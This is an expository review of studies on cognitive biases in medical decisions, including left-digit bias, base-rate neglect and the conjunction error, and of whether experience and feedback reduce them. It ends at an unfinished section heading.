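A birthday should not affect a decision about heart surgery, because nobody's heart changes much overnight. Olenski, Zimerman and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery*, studied patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, who were admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 2006 and 2012. Of those admitted in the two weeks before their 80th birthday, 7.0% (308 of 4,426) had bypass surgery, compared with 5.3% (265 of 5,036) of those admitted in the two weeks after it.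 Guidelines did not recommend operating less at 80, and there was no such gap at the 77th, 78th, 79th, 81st, 82nd or 83rd birthdays.

The researchers attribute this to left-digit bias, the tendency to judge a number by its first digit, which also makes $4.99 seem cheaper than $5.00. A surgeon may think of one patient as "in his seventies" and the other as "in his eighties". Patients and their families may think the same way and be more likely to refuse an operation at 80, and the records don't show whether the reluctance was theirs or the surgeon's.

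Something besides surgery also seems to have changed at the birthday. Hospitals admitted 14% more of these patients in the two weeks after it than in the two weeks before, far too large a gap to be chance. If the later group includes the birthday itself, the extra day would explain about half of the gap. Olenski and colleagues report that the two groups had similar characteristics, but the unexplained increase is a reason to doubt that the groups were interchangeable.

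Deaths within 30 days were also higher after the birthday, at 19.8% against 17.7%. Fewer operations cannot explain the whole increase, because even if every patient who missed surgery because of the birthday had died as a result, deaths would have risen by only 1.7 percentage points, not 2.1. The rest must come from chance, other treatments that changed at 80, or differences between the patients.

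Doctors respond to other round ages too. Marginal Revolution's *Left Digit Bias in Medicine* (2023) describes work by the economist Stephen Coussens, who analyzed more than five million patient records. Patients slightly over 40 were almost 10% more likely to be tested for a heart attack than patients slightly under 40. Doctors are also more likely to transplant a kidney from a donor who died at 69 than from one who had just turned 70.

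Doctors use age 40 as a rule of thumb for heart attack risk, so the jump in testing at that age probably comes from something they learned in training or on the job. A sharp cut-off is easy to remember and may work well for most patients, but it is wrong for those close to 40, since a patient aged 39 years and 11 months has nearly the same risk as one aged 40.

### After a complicated delivery

The health economist Manasvini Singh studied whether complications in one delivery affect how the doctor delivers the next patient's baby. According to UMass Amherst, Singh's university, the data covered 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors at two hospitals over 21 years. After a vaginal delivery with complications, a doctor was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to perform a caesarean on the next patient. After a caesarean with complications, the next patient was 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more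 likely to have a vaginal delivery. The ranges reflect different statistical models.

In an essay for The Conversation, Singh (2021) acknowledges that changing course after a bad result can be a way of learning, and that the best decision is hard to identify when nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. But one case should teach an experienced doctor very little. If 100 of a doctor's first 1,000 vaginal deliveries had complications, another complicated delivery raises the doctor's estimate of the risk from 10% to 10.1%. For a beginner who has seen one complication in ten deliveries, another raises it from 10% to 18%.

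Switching does not look like learning, which should last and be strongest among beginners. Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary published with the study, report that the effect disappeared when the deliveries were more than 72 hours apart and that only the most recent delivery had any influence. They also report that more experienced doctors switched more often, and that doctors who relied more on switching had worse results over time.

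This is the clearest evidence in these records that experience does not protect doctors from bias, and may make them more susceptible. Senior doctors may also have had more freedom to choose the method of delivery, or more difficult patients, and either could have widened the gap. The Veterans Affairs papers and the bypass study do not compare doctors by seniority.

Singh's result held in 2,560 versions of the statistical model, including ones that accounted for fatigue, the number of patients and the time between deliveries. Li and Colby report that switching after a complication did patients a small amount of harm, slightly raising the chance that the mother or baby would die and leading to more outpatient visits.

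Estimates of how many patients got the wrong type of delivery are less reliable. Patient Safety Solutions' *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021) repeats Singh's figures of about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries a year at each hospital. The two hospitals averaged about 2,060 deliveries a year each. Multiplying that by the largest effects, 1.1% and 2.4%, gives 23 and 49, so the figures seem to assume that every delivery followed both a complicated vaginal delivery and a complicated caesarean. The real numbers must be much lower. Records of diagnoses and procedures also contain little information about which method suited a particular patient.

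### Testing for heart attacks

These studies can show that doctors are inconsistent, but they seldom show which patients doctors treated wrongly. To identify such patients, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a machine-learning model on emergency department records to predict how likely a test for a heart attack was to find something worth treating. They then looked for patients whom doctors had tested despite a low predicted risk, or had not tested despite a high one.

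Doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and gained nothing from it, while many high-risk patients went untested and later had heart attacks or died. Payment for each test could explain why doctors test too many people, but it cannot easily explain why the same doctors fail to test the patients who most need it.

Many of the untested patients did badly, which would be surprising if doctors had skipped the test because they saw reassuring signs that the records leave out. A bad outcome does not prove that testing would have prevented it, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts on which doctors tested more patients with shifts on which they tested fewer. Patients arrive on one shift or another largely by chance, and the comparison supported their conclusion that high-risk patients benefit from more testing and low-risk patients do not.

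They also found signs that doctors err because they use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, above all chest pain. The evidence for these psychological causes is only suggestive. The oversimplified picture could come from a bias or from the limits of what anyone can keep in mind during a busy shift, and a model that weighs hundreds of details at once would do better in either case.

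## Do experienced doctors neglect base rates?

A doctor who gives chest pain too much weight may also be giving too little weight to how rarely similar patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. Hospital records do not show what probability the doctor had in mind, so in most research on base-rate neglect, researchers ask doctors to estimate a probability and compare it with the answer from Bayes' rule.

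### The Harvard question

In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues gave a short problem to 60 students and doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease, if you know nothing about the person's symptoms?

Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive, so only one positive result in 51 is correct, or about 2%. According to *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, 27 of the 60 answered 95%, and 11 gave the correct answer of 2%. Casscells and his colleagues concluded that "formal decision analysis was almost entirely unknown" in the group.

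The problem did not give the test's sensitivity, and the calculation above assumes 100%. A less sensitive test would make the right answer even lower than 2%, so the omission does not justify the usual answer.

In 2014 Arjun Manrai and colleagues published a repeat of the survey with 61 students and doctors at a Boston hospital. Again 27 people answered 95%, and 14 gave the right answer. The share of right answers had risen from 18% to 23% in more than three decades, which could easily be due to chance. Both surveys mixed students with senior doctors and were too small to show much about the effect of experience.

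### Four ordinary patients

A puzzle about an unnamed disease may not show how doctors think about patients. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 553 American primary care practitioners, 89% of them doctors and the rest nurse practitioners or physician assistants. They read about four patients of the kind they see every week and estimated each one's chance of having a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative result. A panel of physicians worked out the right answers from published research.

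The table gives the practitioners' median estimates and the panel's ranges. The last column is calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the practitioners' own estimate before the test, using the published likelihood ratio for a positive result.

| Disease and test | Estimate before test | Right answer | Estimate after positive test | Right answer | Bayes' rule from own starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
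| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% | 91% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% | 41–63% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% | 18–23% |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% | 69% |

Every estimate was too high, but base-rate neglect explains only some of the excess. The woman in the mammogram question is 45, with no symptoms or particular risk factors. Practitioners put her chance of cancer before the test at 5%, about 20 times too high. Someone who believed that figure should estimate about 50% after a positive mammogram. Someone who ignored the base rate and treated cancer and no cancer as equally likely would say 93% to 97%. The typical practitioner therefore seems to have used a base rate, but one that was far too high.

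A positive exercise test, by contrast, is weak evidence, only two or three times as likely in a patient with the condition as in one without it. Practitioners who put the chance of the condition at 10% before the test should have raised it to about 20% after a positive result, but they raised it to 70%. Ignoring the base rate, by treating the condition as equally likely to be present or absent before the test, would give 67% to 73%, which is very close to their answer. Greatly overrating the test could also produce that answer, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

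Median estimates can also differ from how individual practitioners revised their own. Morgan and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each practitioner's estimates before and after a test result. For a positive mammogram, the median ratio was 44, above the published range of 13 to 33, so many practitioners gave the result somewhat too much weight as well as overestimating the probability of disease beforehand.

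Practitioners made a different mistake with negative mammograms, neglecting the test result rather than the base rate. Their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer was 5% before the test and still 5% after a negative result, when the correct figure was below 0.05%.

The four right answers are not equally secure, and the mammogram answer is the firmest. The man in the urine question has no pain or difficulty urinating, and doctors do not normally regard bacteria without symptoms as an infection. A practitioner who said 80% after a positive culture may have meant that bacteria were probably present. But 71% of the practitioners would have given him antibiotics, so most of them did not mean only that. The pneumonia figure is also debatable, because the patient had a fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds, and many doctors would trust these signs more than the panel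 did.

The survey also included the Harvard question, this time stating that the sensitivity was 100%. The median answer was still 95%.

Morgan and colleagues reported the estimates of 290 residents and 202 attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training) separately. The attending physicians' median estimates were closer to the truth for breast cancer before the test (2%, against 5% for residents) and for the heart condition (5% against 10%). They were further from it for pneumonia before the X-ray (85% against 80%) and for urinary infection after a positive culture (90% against 77.5%). Both groups had a median of 95% on the Harvard question. Even the attending physicians' 2% for breast cancer was seven to ten times too high, and Morgan and colleagues describe the differences between types of practitioner as small compared with the errors they shared.

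### Does work in medicine reduce the neglect?

Comparing residents with senior doctors cannot isolate the effect of experience, because senior doctors are also older and studied in a different decade, which could create or hide a difference between the groups. In *The Effect of On-the-Job Experience on Base-Rate Neglect*, Araujo, Chabris and Meyer (2025) addressed much of this problem by giving the same kind of task to people who do not work in medicine.

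They reasoned that medical workers constantly see diagnostic test results, and that interpreting each one involves conditional probability. A medical worker with twenty years in the job has done this far more often than one with two years. People in other jobs also grow older and gain work experience, but they seldom have to interpret a positive test. If age or work in general improves people's answers, more experienced workers should do better in both groups, whereas if practice with tests is what helps, they should do better only among medical workers.

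To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose that 60% of new medical workers ignore the base rate completely, compared with 45% of those with twenty years' experience. Among other workers, the figures are 60% and 55%. The gap in medicine is 15 points, but five of those might come from being older, since other workers improve by that much. The remaining ten points are the estimated effect of working in medicine. This estimate is right only if growing older affects both groups equally.

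Araujo and colleagues used three measures, which can disagree with each other:

- whether a person ignored the base rate completely, which they call perfect base-rate neglect;
- how accurate the person's posterior probabilities were;
- how much the person's estimates changed when the base rate changed.

With only one measure, a change of habit could look like an improvement in reasoning. In the mammogram problem that Gigerenzer gave to gynaecologists, the base rate was 1% and the right answer was about 9%. A doctor who has seen many false alarms might distrust all positive results and answer 40% to every question. That is much more accurate than answering 90%, but it still ignores the base rate. If the base rate rose to 20%, the right answer would be 71%, and 40% would be too low. Only the third measure would reveal this habit.

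More experienced medical workers did better on all three measures. Fewer of them ignored the base rate completely, their posterior probabilities were more accurate, and they adjusted their answers more when the base rate changed. Araujo and colleagues found no such difference by experience among the other workers. Base-rate neglect remained common in both groups at every level of experience, and the researchers conclude that experience on the job reduces it without eliminating it.

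The improvement on the third measure is the most informative result because it suggests that experienced medical workers had learned something about how base rates matter, and had not merely become warier of positive tests.

Something other than experience could still explain the difference, and Araujo and colleagues considered several possibilities. Older and younger workers may have had different education. People who handle probabilities badly may be more likely to leave medicine or abandon a survey halfway through, so those who remain would look better than beginners even if nobody had improved. Medical professions may also attract or admit different kinds of people than other jobs do. The last possibility, experience with false positives, would instead explain how the job might teach people about base rates. For example, a nurse may learn the effect of the base rate by watching patients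 with positive screening tests go on to have clear biopsies.

Araujo and colleagues' design suits the question much better than a comparison of residents with attending physicians, but they compared different people at different career stages. The conclusion depends on the gap between the two groups' trends, so it would be weaker if experience also helped the other workers by an amount too small to detect. Medical professionals are also a broader category than doctors. And a person can get better at using a stated base rate while still overestimating real ones, for example by believing that 5% of healthy 45-year-old women have breast cancer.

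Morgan and colleagues' version of the Harvard question gives no clear evidence that experience helps. At least half of the residents answered 95%. The attending physicians' answers were more spread out. About a quarter answered 80% or lower, but about a quarter answered 100%, which is further from the correct answer than the usual 95%. The survey had no group outside medicine and did not vary the base rate, so it could easily have missed the kind of improvement that Araujo and colleagues measured.

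### When doctors supply the numbers themselves

Doctors in a clinic have to estimate for themselves how common a disease is and how accurate a test is, then combine the two estimates. Rottman (2017) tested how well doctors combine their own estimates, so that inaccurate estimates would not count against them.

The participants were 149 residents and 65 physicians who had finished residency an average of ten years earlier. They read about a 53-year-old woman with abdominal pain and alternating constipation and diarrhoea. A second version of the case added weight loss and poor appetite, and a third added narrowed stools and a family history of colorectal cancer. On average, the doctors put her chance of having colorectal cancer at 10%, 29% and 53% in the three versions. They then estimated it again after a positive and a negative result on each of four tests, including a colonoscopy and a test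 for blood in the stool. Finally, they estimated how often each test detects the cancer and how often it gives a false alarm.

Bayes' rule takes a convenient form here. With odds in place of probabilities, it says that

log(odds after the test) = log(likelihood ratio) + log(odds before the test).

Rottman estimated how much weight the doctors' answers gave to each term on the right. A doctor who follows Bayes' rule gives each term a weight of 1, while one who neglects the base rate completely gives the odds before the test a weight of 0.

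Suppose a doctor thinks the chance of cancer is 10% and a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the doctor gives the starting odds their full weight of 1, the estimated chance of cancer after a positive test is 53%. With a weight of one half the estimate is 77%, and with a weight of 0 it is 91%. Moderately underweighting the starting odds can therefore cause a large error when the disease is unlikely to begin with.

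The doctors underused the base rate but did not ignore it, since the weight they gave their own starting odds was clearly between 0 and 1. They gave the likelihood ratio nearly its full weight after a positive result but too little after a negative one. As a result, they tended to overestimate the chance of cancer. About 64% of answers after positive tests, and between 66% and 69% after negative ones, were higher than the doctor's own figures implied. Physicians who had finished residency did not differ significantly from residents in this.

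Even so, Rottman regards the results as some of the most optimistic on human Bayesian reasoning. The answers implied by the doctors' own beliefs accounted for 59% of the variation in the answers they gave. In an earlier experiment with laypeople, the weight on the starting odds ranged from about 0.03 to 0.43. The doctors used their beliefs considerably more, but the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison of experts and novices.

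The procedure may have helped the doctors by giving them prompts that a busy doctor doesn't have. Each doctor estimated the chance of cancer immediately before estimating it again with a test result, which draws attention to the starting figure. Rottman lists this among the likely reasons for their accuracy. The doctors also saw the same woman become steadily more likely to have cancer across the three versions. They described the accuracy of the tests only after giving 24 answers, and some may have chosen figures that fitted those answers.

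A different experiment avoided the prompts by asking about base rates last. Sixty-eight residents at the University of Chicago read five ambiguous cases and divided 100% among the possible diagnoses for each. They then estimated how common each disease was among patients on their hospital's general medicine service. If residents use base rates, those who think a disease is common should tend to judge it more likely in a particular patient. This was true for 21 of the 27 diagnoses. Only three of the 21 relationships were individually significant, but a split this uneven would be very unlikely if base rates had no effect. Asking about base rates last has a drawback, because a resident who has just decided that a patient probably has pneumonia may remember pneumonia as common.

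Earlier evidence that doctors use base rates was harder to interpret. In a 1981 study, doctors' estimates of the probability of pneumonia rose and fell with how well each symptom predicts it. A doctor who knows only that crackling breath sounds point to pneumonia and a stomach ache does not could give the same pattern of answers, though researchers often cited the study as proof that doctors use base rates. The doctors in the study also greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia compared with what X-rays showed.

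The Chicago residents' estimates of how common diseases were at their hospital had an average correlation of about 0.6 with its billing records in each of the three years of training. Over those years the residents came to agree with each other more, but their estimates did not become more accurate. Three years is a short time, and the residents also treated patients elsewhere. Still, if daily work on the ward had been teaching them how common diseases are there, their estimates should have improved.

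Morgan and colleagues and Araujo and colleagues may have reached such different impressions of experience because a doctor can learn on the job that a positive test means less when the disease is rare, without learning which diseases are rare or how rare they are.

### Two steps and one probability

Doctors can also make errors with their own probability estimates when no base rate is involved. A treatment plan often succeeds only if two things happen in sequence. If the first has a 50% chance of happening and the second has an independent 60% chance, the chance of both is 30%. The sequence can never be more likely than either of its steps.

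Researchers asked 215 American physicians to estimate the probability of a two-step outcome and of each step. Of these, 168 (78.1%) rated the sequence as more likely than at least one of its steps. The physicians' estimates for the full sequence exceeded the product of their estimates for the two steps by 12.8%, 19.8% and 18.0% in the study's three scenarios, two of which concerned an obstetric emergency.

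Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps assumes that the steps are independent, so a physician who thinks the first makes the second more likely would be right to estimate above the product. But rating the whole sequence as more likely than one of its steps is an error however the steps are related. The physicians estimated every probability themselves, so distrust of someone else's statistics cannot explain their answers.

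*The probability issue*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health, reports that time since medical school made no difference. The physicians were 54 years old on average, so few were near the start of their careers. The study shows that this error is common even after long practice, but it is poor evidence about whether beginners make it more often. It also qualifies Rottman's optimism, since doctors can use their own beliefs fairly well to interpret a test and still combine them in impossible ways in another setting.

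### Is "neglect" the right word?

The answer 95% to the Harvard question has several possible causes, and only one is a tendency to give base rates too little weight.

Many people who answer 95% may be confusing two conditional probabilities. In the question, 5% of healthy people test positive. Someone who reads this as "5% of people who test positive are healthy" will conclude that the other 95% are ill. They leave out the base rate because their misreading makes it unnecessary, not because they weighed it and judged it unimportant.

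The Harvard question cannot separate this confusion from real base-rate neglect, because a person who understands the 5% false-positive rate correctly but assumes illness and health were equally likely before the test also arrives at 95%. Different numbers could separate them. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%, a person who confused the probabilities would probably say 60% or 80%, and a person who used them correctly but ignored the base rate would say 75%.

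Doctors may also think the stated base rate does not apply to the patient. People are rarely tested for a disease without a reason, and a patient with symptoms is more likely to have it than a member of the public. This is sensible, but it does not justify the usual answer of 95%. If a doctor assumed that 10% of tested patients had the disease, the answer would be 69%. To reach 95%, the doctor would have to assume that almost half of them did. The Harvard question also specified that nothing was known about the person's symptoms, and the woman in Morgan and colleagues' mammogram question had come for an annual visit.

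Some doctors seem to doubt that statistics apply to individuals. Nautilus quotes Donald Redelmeier, a Canadian physician who studies medical decisions: "Eighty percent of doctors don't think probabilities apply to their patients." The figure is an impression, not a measurement. The article also describes a patient with an irregular heartbeat and an overactive thyroid. Staff at the trauma centre blamed the thyroid for the irregular heartbeat without considering far more common causes.

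Psychologists have general explanations that would cover such a case. The Decision Lab's *Why do we rely on specific information over statistics?* reports the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel's view that people ignore base rates because they think they are irrelevant to the case in front of them. Kinnear and Jackson (2017), in *Constructing diagnostic likelihood*, link the neglect to representativeness, the tendency to judge how likely a person is to belong to a group by how typical of it the person looks. A patient with a known thyroid disorder and a racing heart looks typical of thyroid trouble, but a doctor who judges by that resemblance overlooks how often a racing heart has other causes.

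The word "neglect" also obscures large differences in how much people discount base rates. In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) point out that almost all the evidence comes from problems with extreme numbers, such as a disease that affects one person in 1,000. They tried a much wider range of problems and still found the effect, but one group of people almost entirely ignored the base rate and another took almost full account of it. If doctors divide in the same way, Rottman's average weight between 0 and 1 may describe few of them. The decline in complete neglect that Araujo and colleagues found could mean that experience moves some people from one group to the other, while the rest do not change.

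Doctors' main error depends on the task. In Morgan and colleagues' survey it was a mistaken base rate, in Rottman's it was giving the base rate too little weight, and in the Harvard question it was probably often misreading a percentage. Each error makes a positive test look more alarming than it is and may lead to the same unnecessary treatment.

Many people reason better about base rates when the figures appear as counts of patients instead of percentages. But *Physicians neglect base rates, and it matters* (1996) argues that improvement with this format does not prove that doctors have no problem with base rates. Its evidence was a study in which physicians ignored the base rate when reasoning about a realistic case. They also interpreted information relevant to the base rate differently depending on whether they read it early or late in the case, although the order of the information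 should not change how common a disease is.

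## Does a large amount of experience remove a bias?

Medical workers with more years in the job neglect base rates less, but pilots with more flying hours are no better at choosing the landmark that could show they have misjudged their position. So the amount of experience alone cannot explain who improves. People can use a case to correct their judgment only if they find out whether they were right, and many professionals seldom find out.

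### Missing and filtered feedback

A doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never hear of the mistake, because the patient recovers anyway, goes to another hospital or dies. If the doctor does hear of it, it may be weeks later, when they no longer remember which signs pointed to the diagnosis. Outcomes can also mislead. Most people with a viral throat infection get better after a course of antibiotics, but they would have got better without it, so to the doctor who prescribed the drug, it appears to have worked.

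A doctor's decision can also determine which outcomes the doctor learns about. In a hypothetical example, a doctor sees 1,000 patients with chest pain, admits 100 and sends 900 home. Thirty of the admitted patients and nine of those sent home are having a heart attack. The doctor learns the result for everyone admitted but hears about only three of the nine. The doctor's record then shows 70 unnecessary admissions and three missed heart attacks, so admitting fewer people looks sensible, although the doctor actually missed nine. Seeing another 1,000 patients would reduce random error but would not correct for the missing cases, so the doctor would become surer of the same wrong impression.

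Most people do not allow for the missing cases, although they could. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa tested this in 2018 by comparing people who learned from a selected sample of outcomes with people whose feedback was not selected. *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, reports that most participants did not adjust for the selection and were still making poor choices after long experience.

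### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what the person is judging, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it mentally and acted on it without comparing options. The two expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

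Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies meet both conditions. Researchers found that some nurses could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test turned positive, although at first they could not describe how. Detailed interviews about particular babies revealed the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An infected baby soon becomes obviously ill, so the nurses would have found out quickly whether their suspicions were right.

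Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting is Kahneman and Klein's main example of an environment without enough regularity. Over fifteen years, highly educated experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein infer that such forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. This reasoning is close to circular, since they use the experts' failure as evidence that the environment lacks regularities and then use that lack to explain the failure.

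One way to check whether experience has taught experts to use the available cues is to compare their predictions with a formula's. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical predictions of outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. The data therefore contained regularities that experience had not taught the clinicians to use well. Meehl blamed this partly on the clinicians' habit of ignoring base rates when they discussed individual cases.

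Random error also makes clinicians' judgments less accurate. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each model had the same biases as its clinician, so it could be more accurate only because it applied the same weights every time. Practice might therefore make clinicians more accurate by making them more consistent, without changing their biases.

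In some environments, which the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls "wicked", people learn the wrong lesson from experience. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients himself and each case seemed to confirm his skill. The doctors who gave an imaginary drug mostly to patients with a meaningless "highly sensitive" label faced a milder version of the same problem.

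Statistical feedback may also have little effect. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt sure about each new candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity. According to *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* (2026), experts do better when someone scores their explicit predictions against the outcomes.

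### Professions in which experience pays

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, reviewed evidence on which professions develop real expertise. He found it among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The successful professions tended to have predictable problems, repeated tasks, good feedback and objects that stay the same while someone examines them. In these respects, judging soil is easier than predicting what a patient will do.

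Shanteau used this difference to explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts. Decision-making researchers had mostly studied people who predict human behaviour, while researchers on thinking and memory had mostly studied experts in fields such as physics. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions.

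The researchers also held experts to different standards. Those in Klein's tradition compare a professional with the best people in the field, while those in Kahneman's compare the professional with the best possible use of the information, a far more demanding test. An experienced clinician could outperform every beginner and still be less accurate than a formula. Some of the difference between Shanteau's successful and unsuccessful professions may therefore come from how researchers measured performance.

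Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, the one of professions whose experts perform well and the one of professions whose experts perform poorly. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill within a profession "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. An auditor may be expert at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Pilots' skills are divided in the same way. They see the result of each landing within seconds, but they seldom get lost, and they almost always land safely after a doubtful decision to continue. Ten thousand hours of flying therefore give a pilot a lot of practice at landing but few chances to find out that a plan was wrong.

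### Experiments on learning base rates

Researchers can test whether a bias disappears when people get the feedback that professionals lack. *Experience and the base-rate fallacy* (Christensen-Szalanski and Beach, 1982) reports that people used the base rate when they had experienced how it related to the evidence, but not when they had experienced only the base rate. The second group knew how reliable the evidence was and then saw 100 cases, but each case showed only the outcome and not the evidence that went with it.

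The two groups faced different problems. Suppose that 15 of 100 business projects succeed, and that a test identifies successes and failures correctly 80% of the time. The test will be positive for 12 of the 15 successes and 17 of the 85 failures, so a positive result is right 12 times out of 29, or 41% of the time. Someone who has seen all 100 cases with their test results only needs to remember roughly how often the positive ones succeeded, while someone who has seen only that 15 projects succeeded must use Bayes' rule to combine that figure with the test's reliability. Christensen-Szalanski and Beach therefore showed that people can learn how often a sign has been right, but not that they understand why the base rate matters or would adjust if it changed.

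Direct experience does not always remove a bias quickly. In *An Experientially Derived Base-Rate Error in Humans* (1995), Adam Goodie and Edmund Fantino showed college students a colour and asked them to choose which of two colours would prove correct. The students ignored how often each colour was correct and relied on the colour they had been shown. Attempts to motivate them made no significant difference. In 1999 Goodie and Fantino continued a similar task for 1,600 trials, and *Expertise and bias* reports that participants substantially neglected these frequencies at first but came to make nearly optimal choices.

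Participants in such tasks know none of the probabilities beforehand and find out after each choice whether it was right. They can reach the best policy by learning which response is usually right after a given cue, without estimating any probability. Dunwoody, Goodie and Mahan (2005), in *The Use of Base Rate Information as a Function of Experienced Consistency*, found that people whose choices were sensitive to the base rates they had experienced still failed ordinary word problems. Practice with estimates can help too, but Stolarz-Fantino, Fantino and Van Borst (2006) found that the gain from repeated trials with feedback did not last.

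### When a description gets in the way

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested whether knowing the figures helps people learn from feedback. They gave 128 undergraduates the project problem described above. Half the students knew that 15 of the 100 projects were successes and that the test was 80% reliable. The others knew only that some projects succeed and that the test is imperfect. In each of 200 rounds, every student saw a test result and then whether the project had succeeded, with all earlier results listed on the screen.

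In the first round, 56% of the students who had the figures ignored the base rate completely, answering 80% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one. Only 5% gave the right answers. By round 200, the average estimate after a positive test had fallen from 64% to 54% among students with the figures, and from 60% to 46% among those without them, closer to the correct 41%. Students who had the figures but did not ignore the base rate completely at the start learned as well as those without the figures.

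Esponda and colleagues suspected that the figures had made students too sure of a wrong answer. To test this, they told another group, after the first round only, that their answers were wrong. That group's average fell to 43%, so students could learn from the same feedback once they doubted themselves. In another version, students could fix their answer at any point and have the computer repeat it for the remaining rounds, although they could not leave early. Half of the students with the figures fixed their answer after watching 20 rounds or fewer, compared with 6% of those without the figures.

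A simple model separates stubbornness from inattention. It treats a student's estimate as an average of the first answer, *p*, and the frequency actually observed, *f*:

estimate = (*η* × *p* + *σn* × *f*) / (*η* + *σn*).

Here *n* is the number of relevant cases, *η* is the weight the student gives the first answer, measured in cases, and *σ* is the fraction of the evidence the student takes in. Esponda and colleagues estimated *η* at 4.2 for students with the figures and 2.2 for those without, and *σ* at 0.10 and 0.18 respectively. By round 200 a student had seen about 59 positive tests. With these values, the formula gives final estimates of 51% with the figures and 44% without, slightly lower than the students' actual averages. If the students with the figures had kept the same confidence (*η*) but been as attentive (*σ*) as the others, the formula would give about 47.5%. In the model,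 inattention accounts for roughly half of the gap and confidence for the rest.

Even the more attentive students took in less than a fifth of the evidence, though the history stayed on the screen. When the researchers replaced the history with a running count of how often positive tests had been right, average estimates reached 44% with the figures and 41% without them.

Starting with the figures did have some benefit, however. At the end of the main experiment, both groups saw summaries that brought nearly everyone close to the right answer. They then tried a new problem, with the figures but no feedback, in which 95% of projects succeeded and the test was 85% reliable. Of the students who had originally struggled with the figures, 25% completely ignored the success rate, compared with 47% of the other group. Some of the first group had apparently learned why their original answer was wrong,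 while the other group had learned only what to expect in one setting. But after a negative test, the first group still estimated a 41% chance of success, when the correct answer was 77%.

### Why the experiments disagree

Goodie and Fantino's participants had 1,600 trials and started with no theory of the right answer, while Esponda and colleagues' main group had 200 trials and was given figures that seemed to provide it. The number of trials probably explains some of the difference in results, since the main group's estimates were still too high when the experiment stopped, but most of the group's improvement came in the first 100 trials. The rest of the difference is likely to come from the confidence that the figures gave participants. Esponda and colleagues found no earlier experiment that had compared learning with and without such figures in the same population.

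Like the students with the figures, doctors have a ready answer before they see their first patient, because they learn in medical school what a positive test is supposed to mean. Their feedback is much worse than the students', because it is slow, incomplete and never tabulated. But they have decades to learn, and a serious mistake that comes to light may shake their confidence, as the researchers' message shook the students'.

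People may also learn to neglect base rates because doing so has served them well. Goodie and Peter Todd simulated an environment in which base rates changed more often than the accuracy of the cues did. Simulated decision-makers who ignored base rates were right 72% of the time, compared with 74% for those who used Bayes' rule.

Dunwoody (2000), in *The Use of Base Rate Information as a Function of Experienced Consistency*, found that students' use of a base rate depended on their earlier experience with it. In his first experiment, 44 students had 200 trials in which either the base rate or the accuracy of a coloured cue kept changing, followed by 100 trials that were the same for both groups. Green was correct 70% of the time overall, but after a blue cue green and blue were equally likely to be correct, so either choice was reasonable. After a blue cue, students who had seen a steady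 base rate chose green 56% of the time, and those who had seen a changing one chose it 37% of the time. A second experiment suggested that how useful the base rate had been mattered more than how steady it had been. *Teaching Pigeons to Commit Base-Rate Neglect* reports that pigeons also began to neglect base rates after long training with informative cues.

### Volleyball players and chess masters

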